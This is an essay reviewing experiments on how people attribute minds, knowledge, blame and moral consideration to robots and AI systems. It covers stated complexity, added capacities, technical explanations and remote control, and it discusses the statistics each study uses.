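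Nobody seems to have published a test in which the builder changes, the robot's functions stay the same and participants say whether it knows or feels anything. Buckwalter and Phelan's conclusion concerns functional assumptions about a robot they call simple, so we can't infer from it how a more prestigious builder would have affected people's judgements. In the original experiment, Jimmy and the undergraduate Timmy both came from a state university, so the institution's influence can't be measured from the answers. Researchers who returned to Jimmy mostly studied other questions. Sytsma explains that when the philosophers Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols repeated the experiment on seeing, they changed only the question and the colour of the target box. In his own replications, Sytsma also kept Jimmy's opening description and varied the answer options.

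Studies also tend to keep descriptions like "simple" and "complex" the same across versions of a story. According to PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm*, the psychologists Ward, Wegner and Olsen had participants read about George, a "highly complex social robot". Participants attributed more mind to George when they read that someone had stabbed it with a scalpel. This comparison tested the effects of harm, so it doesn't show whether calling George highly complex made any difference. Comparing George with Jimmy doesn't show this either, because the two robots appear in different stories and participants answered different questions about them.

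Research on AI systems without bodies has not filled this gap. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that researchers have done little direct work on why people come to see AI as conscious.

Wang and Krumhuber's study with pictures of robots is probably the closest thing to a test of reputation. Low economic value made robots seem worse at thinking, but high economic value did not make them seem better at it than robots with no description. Neither changed the emotion scores much. If builders' reputations work similarly, a poor one would lower people's opinion of a robot's thinking more than a good one would raise it, and neither would much affect their opinion of its feelings. This is only a guess, because a robot's value to companies is different from its builders' standing.

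The experiment would face the problem that Phelan describes in *Attribution functionalism*, because people make assumptions about how an agent from a famous laboratory functions, just as they do about one with a body. The functional explanation is initially more plausible for prestige than for bodies, since someone might understandably think that feelings require flesh, but there is little apparent reason to think that they require a well-known manufacturer.

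### A complex program

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, varied the stated complexity of artificial beings, but they asked how wrong it would be to harm the beings, not whether they had minds. They ran a conjoint experiment with 1,163 people in the United States. Market researchers use this method to find out which product features matter to customers, who choose repeatedly between two products whose features vary at random.

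Each of the 1,163 participants made 13 choices. Each choice showed two artificial beings side by side in a table, and the participant chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm. The tables covered seven features, which the researchers picked at random for each participant from a list of 11. Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". For example, one being's program for deciding how to behave might be complex to a great extent and the other's not at all complex. Together, the participants evaluated 30,238 descriptions.

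Random variation makes it possible to isolate the effect of a single feature. Beings with very complex programs were, on average, no more emotional, cooperative or humanlike than beings with simple programs. If participants nevertheless chose them more often, the complexity must have been responsible. Statisticians call the difference an average marginal component effect, because it averages over all the combinations of other features that happened to appear. For complexity, it comes from a regression of the form:

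> *Y* = *a* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*G* + error

Here *Y* is 1 if the participant chose the being as the one it was worse to harm, and 0 otherwise. *S* is 1 if the being's program was somewhat complex, and *G* is 1 if it was complex to a great extent. Both are 0 if the program was not complex at all, so *a* is the proportion of such beings that participants chose. The estimates of *b*₁ and *b*₂ were 0.055 and 0.091, so participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose a being whose program was complex to a great extent than one whose program was not complex at all.

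Participants chose one being from each pair, so the average being had a 50% chance of being chosen. Assuming the three levels of complexity appeared equally often, participants chose about 45% of the beings whose programs were not complex and 54% of those whose programs were very complex. The same calculation gives 38% and 62% for moral judgement, the most influential feature.

The next table gives the estimates, in percentage points, for the eight features with these three levels. Each estimate is relative to a being that did not have the feature at all.

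| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Complexity had the smallest effect in this group, less than half that of expressing emotions. Its effect did not differ significantly from those of language and autonomy, so it may not be the weakest feature. The difference from damage avoidance was only just significant, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Complexity was clearly much less influential than the features at the top of the table. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for repeated choices by the same participant.

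This result would have been hard to predict from people's opinions about what matters. Before the main experiment, Ladak and colleagues asked a separate group to rate how important 24 features were for moral consideration. Complexity ranked ninth, just behind recognising emotions, but recognising emotions had twice as much effect on participants' choices in the main experiment.

The tables described intelligence as using capacities such as memory, learning and planning to achieve goals, and gave it only two levels, "somewhat" and "to a great extent". Moving from the lower level to the higher one made participants 8.4 points more likely to choose a being, compared with 3.6 points for the same step in complexity. Both features make a being sound advanced, but the description of intelligence also includes what the being can do. The two effects may not be directly comparable because, as Ladak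 and colleagues point out, people may understand "somewhat" differently when it describes a program's complexity and when it describes a being's intelligence.

### Complexity as a clue

The 9-point effect shows that stated complexity can influence people even when they have other information about a machine. Perhaps complexity matters to them in itself, or perhaps they treat it as a sign of capacities not listed in the table.

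In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, a longer preprint about the same experiment, Ladak, Harris and Anthis found no systematic interactions between features. A complex program therefore mattered about as much for beings that expressed emotions as for beings that did not. This counts against the idea that participants used complexity only to infer capacities they had already been told about.

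Participants could still have used complexity to guess at features they weren't shown. Each participant saw only seven features, so anyone whose tables included complexity had a 40% chance of seeing nothing about whether the beings expressed emotions. None of the tables included information about whether a being was conscious, or whether damage to it would cause anything like distress. A further analysis could test whether complexity had a larger effect on participants who saw no information about emotions, as it should have if complexity is mainly a clue to emotions.

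Complexity was the only feature whose effect depended on which side of the table a being appeared on. A very complex program increased a being's chances by about five points less on the right than on the left. There is no obvious reason for this difference, and the researchers advise taking it into account when interpreting the 9-point figure.

### Companions, workers and experimental subjects

Purpose was one of the other three features, and its effect was about as large as that of complexity. Participants were 9.9 points less likely to choose beings that worked for a business than beings meant for social companionship. The difference was 11.5 points for beings meant for entertainment and 8.2 points for the subjects of scientific experiments. The confidence intervals for these three differences overlap, so the effect of purpose seems to depend on whether a being is a companion.

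This fits Wang and Krumhuber's finding that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot of high social value. It also improves on their experiments, which did not separate a robot's purpose from the emotional abilities it suggests. In the conjoint experiment, the tables described companions as no better, on average, than other beings at expressing or recognising emotions. In the preprint, Ladak and colleagues take the remaining effect as a sign that purpose matters in itself. But 40% of the participants who learned about purpose were not told whether the beings expressed emotions, and they too may have assumed that companions did.

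The last of the 11 features was the body. Compared with having no body, a humanlike body made participants 15.9 points more likely to choose a being, and a robotic body made them 6.6 points more likely.

### Why the wrongness of harm is a different question

None of these figures measures the effect of a feature on mental state attribution. Ladak and colleagues deliberately described what the beings did, writing that a being "expresses emotions" rather than that it has them. They wanted people who think an artificial being could never feel anything to be able to answer too. Participants could infer that a being that expressed emotions also felt them, but the experiment did not measure how many did.

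People can also have reasons to protect things that have no mind. Most would think it wrong to smash a medieval clock, partly because it is intricate and irreplaceable. Participants could have thought it wrong to harm a very complex program for similar reasons, without thinking that it had feelings. An agent's purpose could also affect judgements about harm without affecting judgements about its mind. Someone might think it less wrong to harm the subject of a scientific experiment because being harmed is roughly what it is there for, whatever it feels.

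The features at the top of the table suggest that something besides suffering influenced the choices. Moral judgement and cooperation concern how a being treats others, not what it can feel. Ladak and colleagues propose that people find AI threatening and give the most consideration to artificial beings with good intentions. They also asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, and almost half said they had picked beings whose features made them seem more human. Seeming more human could mean having feelings, but it could just as well mean having a human face or being nice.

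Damage avoidance had only about half the effect of moral judgement, although it comes closest to the outward role of pain. Participants may not have been thinking mainly about pain, or they may have been but did not take damage avoidance as a sign of it. The second explanation is plausible because people denied that the robot Jimmy felt pain even though it avoided the electric shock.

It would therefore be valuable to add a question about minds to the experiment. Researchers could show people the same tables and ask which being is more likely to feel pain, or to know what it is doing. Stated complexity might strongly affect judgements about knowing but hardly affect judgements about pain. Ladak and colleagues could cite only one earlier experiment on complexity and perceived mind, and its participants learned about an AI's program rather than simply being told that it was complex.

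### Three versions of Jarvis

One experiment on added capacities included a question about a mental state. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) studied when people start to blame an AI system for taking a risk. In their story, a farming company relies on a robot named Jarvis to manage its potato fields. Jarvis is aware of a 20% probability that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. In half of the versions nobody is harmed, and in the other half the pollution makes many people in the area seriously ill.

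Kneer and Stuart wrote three versions of the robot:

- **Unsophisticated.** Jarvis has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. It has a limited ability to interact with people and no theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and feel.
- **Semi-sophisticated.** Jarvis has the concepts of pollution and human health as well. It can interact through language, and it forms hypotheses about people's mental states and tests them against what it observes.
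- **Sophisticated.** Jarvis can do all of this and also develops something analogous to human emotions. It learns distress by association with a low battery or an overheated motor, and flourishing by association with a stable internal state.

Each of the 347 participants read one version with one outcome. They used seven-point scales to rate whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser would put local people's health at risk, whether it was wrong for Jarvis to use it and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They then answered similar questions about the company.

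The version of the robot had a large effect on the answers about knowledge, with a partial eta squared of 0.347. This statistic compares the variation that goes with one factor to the variation that no factor in the experiment explains:

> partial η² = SS(capacity) / [SS(capacity) + SS(error)]

SS is the sum of squares, the usual measure of variation. A value of 0.347 means that the differences between the three robots accounted for about 35% of the variation in people's answers about knowledge, after setting aside variation due to the outcome and its interaction with capacity. For blame the figure was 0.131, which is still considerable. On average, whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to answers about knowledge or blame.

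Participants gave the unsophisticated version of the robot Jarvis significantly lower ratings for knowledge and blame than the semi-sophisticated or sophisticated versions. The latter two did not differ significantly on either question, so the quasi-emotions apparently had no effect on these ratings. Judgements of whether Jarvis had acted wrongly did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

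### What Jarvis needs in order to know

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame an AI system once it has a theory of mind. Their experiment can't establish this, because the semi-sophisticated robot gained new concepts and better language along with a theory of mind, and any of these could have changed people's answers.

The new concepts seem the most likely explanation for the answers about knowledge. Participants were asked whether Jarvis knew about a risk to human health, and the unsophisticated Jarvis has no concept of human health. It may be aware that something could happen to the groundwater without being able to think that people might get ill as a result. In functional terms, it lacks a state that could connect the fertiliser with illness and lead it to choose a different fertiliser. Participants who denied that it knew about the risk drew a sensible conclusion from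 what they had read. The story may also have puzzled them, since this Jarvis is somehow aware of a chance of pollution without having the concept of pollution.

Theory of mind is less directly connected to the question. Kneer and Stuart suggest that an agent with no understanding of human mental life, particularly pain, can't fully grasp what harm is. That is possible, but people can presumably know that a chemical is bad for someone's liver without considering how that person feels. Theory of mind might matter more for blame. Kneer and Stuart also suggest that blame is partly social feedback, so there is little point in directing it at something that can't understand it.

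A separate experiment could test this by giving one robot the concepts of pollution and human health but no theory of mind, and another a theory of mind but neither concept. If people look for the relevant concepts, they should say that the first robot knew about the danger and the second did not. They might still blame neither robot very much.

Answers about the company are some evidence that participants thought about what each robot could do. They agreed more strongly that Shill & Co. had knowingly put people at risk, and had acted wrongly, when it left its fields to the unsophisticated Jarvis. Kneer and Stuart interpret this as a shift of blame from the company to more capable robots. But the effect on blame for the company narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). A simpler explanation for the other two results is that it is a bad idea to put a robot with no concept of human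 health in charge of fertiliser.

### Sophistication in general

Adding quasi-emotions to the semi-sophisticated robot had no detectable effect on the answers about knowledge. If a general impression of sophistication had produced those answers, the robot with quasi-emotions should have scored highest, because it has every capacity of the semi-sophisticated robot and an unusual extra one. Quasi-emotions are also the capacity least relevant to knowing whether fertiliser makes people ill. This suggests that people looked for capacities relevant to knowing about the risk and did not simply attribute more knowledge to whichever robot sounded more advanced.

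The argument would fail if the semi-sophisticated robot's ratings were already close to 7, the top of the scale, because quasi-emotions could then hardly raise them further. The ratings may have been that high. All participants had learned that Jarvis was aware of a possible danger to the groundwater. Once they also knew that it understood pollution and human health, they had little reason to deny that it knew people's health was at risk. Kneer and Stuart present their averages only in a bar chart and don't test for a ceiling effect.

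The answers about blame make a ceiling effect less convincing as the full explanation. Nobody gets ill in half of the stories, and many people hesitate to blame a machine, so the average blame rating was probably some way below the maximum. Yet quasi-emotions did not raise it significantly either. But only about 115 people read each version, so a small increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

Participants may also have thought the sophisticated robot was no more advanced than the semi-sophisticated one. A robot that talks to people and tests theories about their minds already sounds impressive, and learning about distress from a low battery may not add much. Kneer and Stuart did not include a manipulation check on how advanced each robot seemed, so we can't exclude the possibility that people require some general level of sophistication before they attribute knowledge, and that only the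 unsophisticated Jarvis fell short of it.

Results from outside the farm make a general effect of sophistication look less likely. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) found that people were less likely to perceive consciousness in AI responses that mainly delivered facts, however accurate or extensive the knowledge. The study asked about consciousness and used text that participants knew was AI-generated, so it does not bear directly on Jarvis. But it is another case where a sign of intelligence did not make people rate every part of a machine's mind more highly.

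### Adding capacities or taking them away

The unsophisticated Jarvis is unusual because participants read that it lacks certain concepts and has no theory of mind. These statements may have caused the low ratings, and people might have credited Jarvis with knowledge if the story had not mentioned its abilities at all.

An experiment with an earlier Jarvis supports this interpretation. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 participants a similar story about fertiliser, in which Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. The story briefly described the robot as "equipped with artificial intelligence" and able to "take his own decisions". It did not list any concepts or mention theory of mind. Depending on the version, Jarvis either knew or did not know that the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater.

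Kneer and Stuart report in the later paper that participants attributed mental states to the AI system to the same degree as to the human and the company. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to be most hesitant about the robot's knowledge. What the agent knew had a clear effect on how wrong its action seemed (partial eta squared = 0.189), but whether the agent was a human, a company or a robot made no significant difference overall.

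So people were willing to say that a robot knew something even when they had heard almost nothing about its capacities. Perhaps they assumed that anything able to manage a farm and make its own decisions must understand what pollution is. If so, the semi-sophisticated Jarvis scored well because its description confirmed what people would have assumed anyway, and the unsophisticated Jarvis scored badly because its description contradicted that assumption. The comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier story stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, while the later one mentioned a 20% probability. A fourth version of the later story that left out Jarvis's capacities would have settled the question.

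Wang and Krumhuber's results for economic value fit this account too. People may start with a fairly high opinion of how well a robot can think, so they learn little from a flattering description and more from an unflattering one. We should not expect the same for judgements of a robot's capacity to feel, because the emotion scores were low enough to leave plenty of room for a description to raise them.

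### A missing question about feeling

Unfortunately, Kneer and Stuart asked no questions about Jarvis's feelings, even though only the sophisticated version has anything like emotions. If people judge each mental state by the capacities relevant to it, quasi-emotions should have little effect on whether they think Jarvis knows about a danger and a larger effect on whether they think it can feel distress. Kneer and Stuart tested only the prediction about knowledge.

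The second half is far from certain. In the story, Jarvis links distress to a low battery or a hot motor, which is supposed to help it grasp what humans feel. Readers could take this to mean that Jarvis understands the word "distress" better, not that it is ever distressed. They also learn what causes the state but not what Jarvis does as a result. On a functional account, the description might be more convincing if an overheated motor also made Jarvis stop working, look for shade and avoid hot fields afterwards.

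*Feeling robots and human zombies* also described a machine as capable of feeling, but to test what makes machines unnerving. Its hypothesis was that people are unnerved by machines they think can feel and sense, not by machines they think can plan and act. One experiment examined whether a machine capable of experience would be unnerving even if it didn't look human. Someone could find the idea of a feeling machine creepy without believing that the machine in front of them feels anything, so it remains unclear whether adding emotional capacities to a description persuades people that a robot has feelings.

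## Explaining how the machine works inside

Someone who hears that a robot runs a complex program still has to imagine how the program works. A technical description explains a machine's components, program or method of operation, which leaves less to imagine. A technical description of Jimmy, the robot that moves coloured boxes, might explain that the camera measures the light from each box, the program compares the measurements with a stored value for blue, and the wheels turn until the closest match is straight ahead.

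Some readers might find this impressive and become more willing to say that Jimmy sees blue. Others might feel that they now know how Jimmy finds the right box, and that it does so without seeing anything.

### Impressive details and mere mechanism

A technical description could lead readers to attribute more mental states to Jimmy by making the robot sound more advanced. Even readers who can't follow the details notice how many there are and may conclude that the robot is sophisticated. If so, details unrelated to seeing, such as the gear ratios of the wheels, should increase these attributions about as much as details of the camera. Judgements about thinking should probably rise more than judgements about feeling.

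The same description could lower attributions of mental states because people often use such states to explain behaviour. Someone who watches Jimmy roll up to the blue box may suppose that it saw the box and wanted to move it. Once they learn how the camera and program produce the movement, they no longer need seeing and wanting to explain it. If this account is right, learning the gear ratios should make no difference, since they don't explain why Jimmy chose the blue box. Learning about the camera and program should lower attributions most among people who had found the behaviour puzzling.

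Functional role complicates both predictions. An account of Jimmy's program may reveal a function readers had not suspected, or show that Jimmy lacks one they had assumed. Under attribution functionalism, a technical description could therefore change people's answers in either direction. The theory predicts no change only if readers learn nothing new about what the robot's states do.

### Algorithms in the news

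Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, found some sign of an increase. They used seven real events reported in the media. In one, an AI judge of a beauty contest chose mostly light-skinned winners, and the media portrayed it as racist. Shank and DeSanti varied whether the moral violation occurred and whether participants read information about the AI's algorithm.

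Participants who read about the algorithm attributed marginally more mind to the AI. In psychology, "marginally" usually means a result just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the increase may well be due to chance.

If the increase is real, perceived sophistication is only one possible reason for it. Participants who read about the algorithm were also more likely to report that a moral violation had occurred. People who think that someone has done wrong usually look for a culprit, which has to be something with a mind. Participants who perceived more mind in the AI also tended to see its behaviour as more intentional and more wrong, but this correlation doesn't show which judgement came first. Participants may also have learned something about function from the information, since an algorithm that picks winners based on skin colour does part of what a prejudice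 does in a person.

### Mechanisms and agents

The case for a decrease comes mainly from philosophy. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, a master's thesis at Georgia State University, criticised famous examples like Ned Block's nation of people who imitate a brain and John Searle's room full of Chinese symbols. Each example explains a system's behaviour by the causal roles of its physical parts. Adleberg called this a mechanistic explanation and argued that it discourages readers from attributing consciousness to the system, whether or not the system is conscious:

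1. People who can explain a system's behaviour by the interaction of its parts are unlikely to see it as an agent.
2. People who don't see a system as an agent don't find it intuitive that the system is conscious.
3. So people who read a mechanistic description of a system are unlikely to find it intuitive that the system is conscious.

Adleberg uses "agent" to mean anything that responds to its surroundings and causes its own actions, so a frog can be an agent. This definition is much less demanding than the one in the survey by Gray and colleagues, where agency included self-control, planning and morality.

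The second premise comes from a model by the philosopher Adam Arico and colleagues (2011). They gave participants two seconds to accept or reject pairings such as an insect and "feels pain". Participants attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects in 70% of trials, to plants in 10% and to vehicles in 6%. Insects behave more like agents than cars do, but they also have living bodies, so this comparison can't establish that agency explains the difference.

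For the first premise, Adleberg drew on a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. When asked to write down what happened, 33 of 34 viewers described the shapes as agents. Later research found that people don't usually describe shapes this way when they move in a straight line at a constant speed. In Adleberg's view, this is because a push is enough to explain such movement.

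Adleberg also cited a 2007 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues. Their participants attributed less free will and moral responsibility to characters when the story explained their behaviour in terms of neuroscience instead of thoughts, desires and plans. This is closer to testing the effect of technical description, but the psychological version mentioned mental states outright, which may have raised its ratings without the neuroscience lowering the others. The study also measured judgements of responsibility, and someone can have a mind without being responsible for anything.

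The last piece of evidence came from brain scans by Anthony Jack and colleagues. They found that reasoning about people's mental states activated one network of brain regions and suppressed another, while reasoning about physical mechanisms did the reverse. Adleberg compared the two kinds of reasoning to a microphone and an infrared detector that share one power source. The detector can't pick up infrared light while the microphone is on, but that is no reason to think there is no infrared light.

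However, Jack and colleagues' participants thought about different things in the two tasks. Some read about a character with a false belief, and others about a flare fired from a moving snowmobile. People find it hard to reason in both ways at once, but we can't infer from this what they will conclude about a single machine. A participant who reads how a robot works and then has to say whether it feels pain has time to switch from one way of reasoning to the other.

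Robots are a difficult case for Adleberg because they move and respond to events, and some have cameras that look like eyes, yet people mostly deny that they feel anything. Adleberg suggests that we override our first impression because we already know that robots are mechanisms. Someone who had never heard of robots would probably think that R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, was conscious. If this is right, a technical description should change judgements about robots less than judgements about unfamiliar systems, because readers already assume that a robot's parts explain what it does. It remains unclear why people who know that robots are mechanisms still say that Jimmy sees red.

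Adleberg proposed a new experiment but did not report carrying it out. All participants would read the same account of a system such as Searle's room. Some would see pictures of the person inside consulting the instructions, and others would see the room from outside as it communicated with Chinese speakers. Adleberg predicted that the second group would be much more willing to attribute conscious states to the system. The advantage of this design is that both groups would know the same facts about how the room works.

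### Unpredictable gadgets

If people use minds to explain puzzling behaviour, they should attribute more mind to a machine when they can't predict what it will do. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010) by asking 32 people to rate 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. The others read only that it would do one or the other. Each participant saw half of the gadgets described as predictable and half as unpredictable.

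Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones, a small but significant difference. Perceived sophistication can't easily explain this difference, because participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient (3.34 versus 4.11).

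Waytz and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 people in a brain scanner. Asked to rate on a five-point scale whether each gadget had "a mind of its own", participants gave unpredictable gadgets 2.73 and predictable gadgets 1.58. Unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that people use when they think about other minds. The researchers took this as a sign that the ratings were more than a figure of speech. But the region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, so the scans are only modest support for that conclusion.

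The description of Clocky also confounds predictability with the owner's control. The owner decides what the predictable clock will do but has no say over the unpredictable one. Participants may have attributed more mind to the unpredictable clock because its behaviour seemed to be its own, rather than because they couldn't predict it.

Another experiment avoids this problem. At a museum in Chicago, 55 visitors used a computer to ask a robot named Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. They did not know that the answers came in a random order. Visitors who got five yeses and five noes rated Asimo's mental qualities at an average of 1.87 out of 5, compared with 1.57 for those who got eight yeses and 1.26 for those who got eight noes. Ratings were significantly higher for the even mix than for the two uneven mixes combined, but not significantly higher than for the mostly-yes mix alone. The averages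 were low in all of these experiments, so unpredictability made people somewhat less sure that a machine was mindless but seldom convinced them that it had a mind.

Nobody told these participants how the gadgets worked. Waytz and colleagues' theory implies that an explanation should lower attributions of mind if it makes the machine easier to predict. Adleberg's argument implies that it should lower them if it shows how the behaviour results from the interaction of parts. An explanation that does one usually does the other, but not always. Suppose people learn that Clocky has a circuit that chooses at random between running and jumping. They now know why it behaves as it does but still can't predict which it will do. Adleberg's argument implies that they should attribute less mind to Clocky, while Waytz and colleagues' theory gives little reason to expect their ratings to change.

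### The same facts in different words

Technical descriptions usually differ from everyday ones in both vocabulary and content. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) tried to change only the vocabulary. They wrote two descriptions of NAO, a small humanoid robot, that were meant to convey the same facts, but one presented the robot as having more of a mind.

Online participants saw a picture of NAO with one of the descriptions, then rated its mental capacities from 1 to 5. The average was 2.79 with the high-mind description and 2.14 with the low-mind one (d = 0.76). An explanation in mechanical language might therefore lower attributions even if readers learn nothing new from it. But two descriptions can be true of the same robot and still suggest different abilities. A robot that "remembers your name" sounds more likely to remember other things about you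 than one that "stores your name." The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought NAO could do.

In a laboratory, they then had 99 people read one of the same two descriptions and play the Tower of Hanoi with NAO, taking turns to move a stack of discs from one pole to another. Afterwards, players rated the robot at 2.50 with the high-mind description and 2.31 with the low-mind one, a non-significant difference. With some players, NAO gestured, looked at them and praised good moves, and with others it did little more than play. This had no significant effect either, although the sociable version had scored clearly higher in an online experiment with videos (d = 0.82).

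Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that someone who meets a robot has so much other information that no single cue makes much difference. This is plausible, but they thought of it only after seeing the results. The laboratory effect was not significantly smaller than the online one (p = 0.069), and they estimated that a proper comparison might need more than 200 people. In addition, the laboratory participants were students, and they rated NAO after a game instead of immediately after reading about it. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a written explanation will have the same effect on people who go on to use the machine.

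In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic wording in much longer texts. In their main comparison, 718 participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Where one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

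The wording had little or no effect on participants' opinions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of it or whether it will replace human workers. Such opinions can change, as those of another 97 people did after they read articles about the dangers of AI. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether AI has a mind, so their result doesn't contradict the online effect for NAO. People might attribute more thought to a system without changing their opinion of how it will affect jobs.

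### Who is in control

In the dissertation *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, Gary (2014) found a much larger effect from telling people whether a robot acted on its own. In one experiment, 80 online participants watched a video of a humanoid robot, Robovie, helping a man named Matt to design a rock garden. They also saw a photograph of a hidden room where an experimenter had been sitting. Half read that the experimenter was only monitoring the recording while Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own. The other half read that the experimenter was controlling all three.

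Participants then rated Robovie from 0 to 6 on the seven capacities that make up agency in Gray and colleagues' survey:

| How capable is Robovie of ... | Acting on its own | Remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| remembering things | 4.15 | 2.07 |
| making plans and working toward a goal | 3.88 | 1.50 |
| thinking | 2.98 | 1.27 |
| conveying thoughts or feelings | 2.85 | 1.53 |
| restraining desires, emotions or impulses | 2.83 | 1.18 |
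| telling right from wrong | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| understanding how others feel | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| Average | 2.95 | 1.38 |

The averages differ by more than one standard deviation (d = 1.08), although everyone watched the same robot do the same things. The information made no difference to the ratings of Matt, who scored just over 5 in both groups. Since no group watched the video without an explanation, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to autonomy raising the ratings and how much to remote control lowering them.

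A functional explanation fits these answers well. If an experimenter is choosing Robovie's words, the experimenter remembers what Matt said and plans what to show him next, so Robovie needs no states that do these jobs. The result also supports Sytsma and Machery's decision to exclude participants who thought that someone was steering Jimmy. But perceived sophistication is a confound, because a robot that can hold a conversation by itself is far more advanced than one that works like a puppet, and Gary's participants surely knew that.

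A further experiment, with 240 participants, helps a little. Gary varied separately whether Robovie's speech, movement and gaze were its own, and found that speech in particular raised attributions of agency. People may have been looking for signs of memory and thought, since conversation requires more of both than moving across a room. Or they may just have thought that speech is the hardest of the three to engineer.

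In a final study, Gary interviewed 48 adults about whether it would be unfair to deny Robovie credit for its work. They were more willing to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation when it acted on its own, but they said it could not experience unfairness. Learning that a robot controls its own behaviour may therefore persuade people that it deserves credit, but not that it can feel slighted.

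### Telling people about next-word prediction

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that some users can't see how a computer could produce a chatbot's replies, and that believing the chatbot is conscious gives them a coherent explanation. If so, explaining how the replies are produced might weaken the belief. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends teaching people how AI systems produce their outputs, and repeats Murray Shanahan's advice to step back from the conversation periodically and recall how language models work.

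Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested an explanation of how language models work. They assigned 470 adults in the United States, none of them AI specialists, to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It explained that to continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", a model picks out clues in the sentence, assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and selects one of the most probable, such as "beach". Another video presented language models as tools and gave tips for using them, and the third presented them as possible companions.

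All participants then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups) and emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62). It had no effect on ratings of physiological capacities such as feeling tired. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. They found a similar effect nine months later with 604 new participants. The pictures may have contributed, because the companion video showed the model as a robot figure and the machine video showed it as a box.

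The explanation of next-word prediction, however, did not reliably change which capacities people attributed to language models. Its viewers had evidently learned something from it. They felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing, and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. In the later study, they also relied least of all the groups on a model's self-contradictory answers.

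The emotional ratings had little room to fall because they were already close to the bottom of the scale, but this can't explain why the cognitive ratings didn't change. Perhaps the two effects of technical description cancelled each other out. The video reduced conversation to a calculation of probabilities, but it also told viewers that a model learns from more text than a human could read in thousands of years, and compared a part of the program called "attention" to the way a person pays attention to clues. Or perhaps people don't think next-word prediction has much to do with whether something can remember or reason. The averages are compatible with both explanations.

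In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. They then showed the participants Day's instructions, its profiles of them and its goal for each conversation. Some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. The study had no control group and focused mainly on who seemed to be in control, so it can't show how much the explanation changed anyone's view of Day's mind. It does suggest that the same explanation can affect people in opposite ways, which an average would hide.

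### Detail, level and function

The amount of detail doesn't seem to determine whether an explanation raises or lowers attributions. An explanation of next-word prediction lasting nearly five minutes had no reliable effect, while the presence of a hidden operator shifted ratings by more than a point and a half on Gary's seven-point scale. None of these experiments varied the amount of detail alone, so it may still matter when everything else is equal.

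The level of the explanation is a better candidate for what changes people's judgements. Chen and colleagues based their videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings, by what it is designed to do, and by its beliefs, desires and intentions. Only the video that used intentions changed people's ratings of mental capacities. But it also presented the model as a companion, and Wang and Krumhuber found that people attribute more emotion to a robot with that purpose anyway. Goals don't always suggest a mind, either, since Day's goals disenchanted some users, perhaps because they turned out to be the researchers' goals. Content matters even when an explanation appears to show a machine's thoughts. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people perceived a chatbot's empathy differently depending on whether the "thinking" they saw before each reply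 expressed emotional support or expertise, or they saw none.

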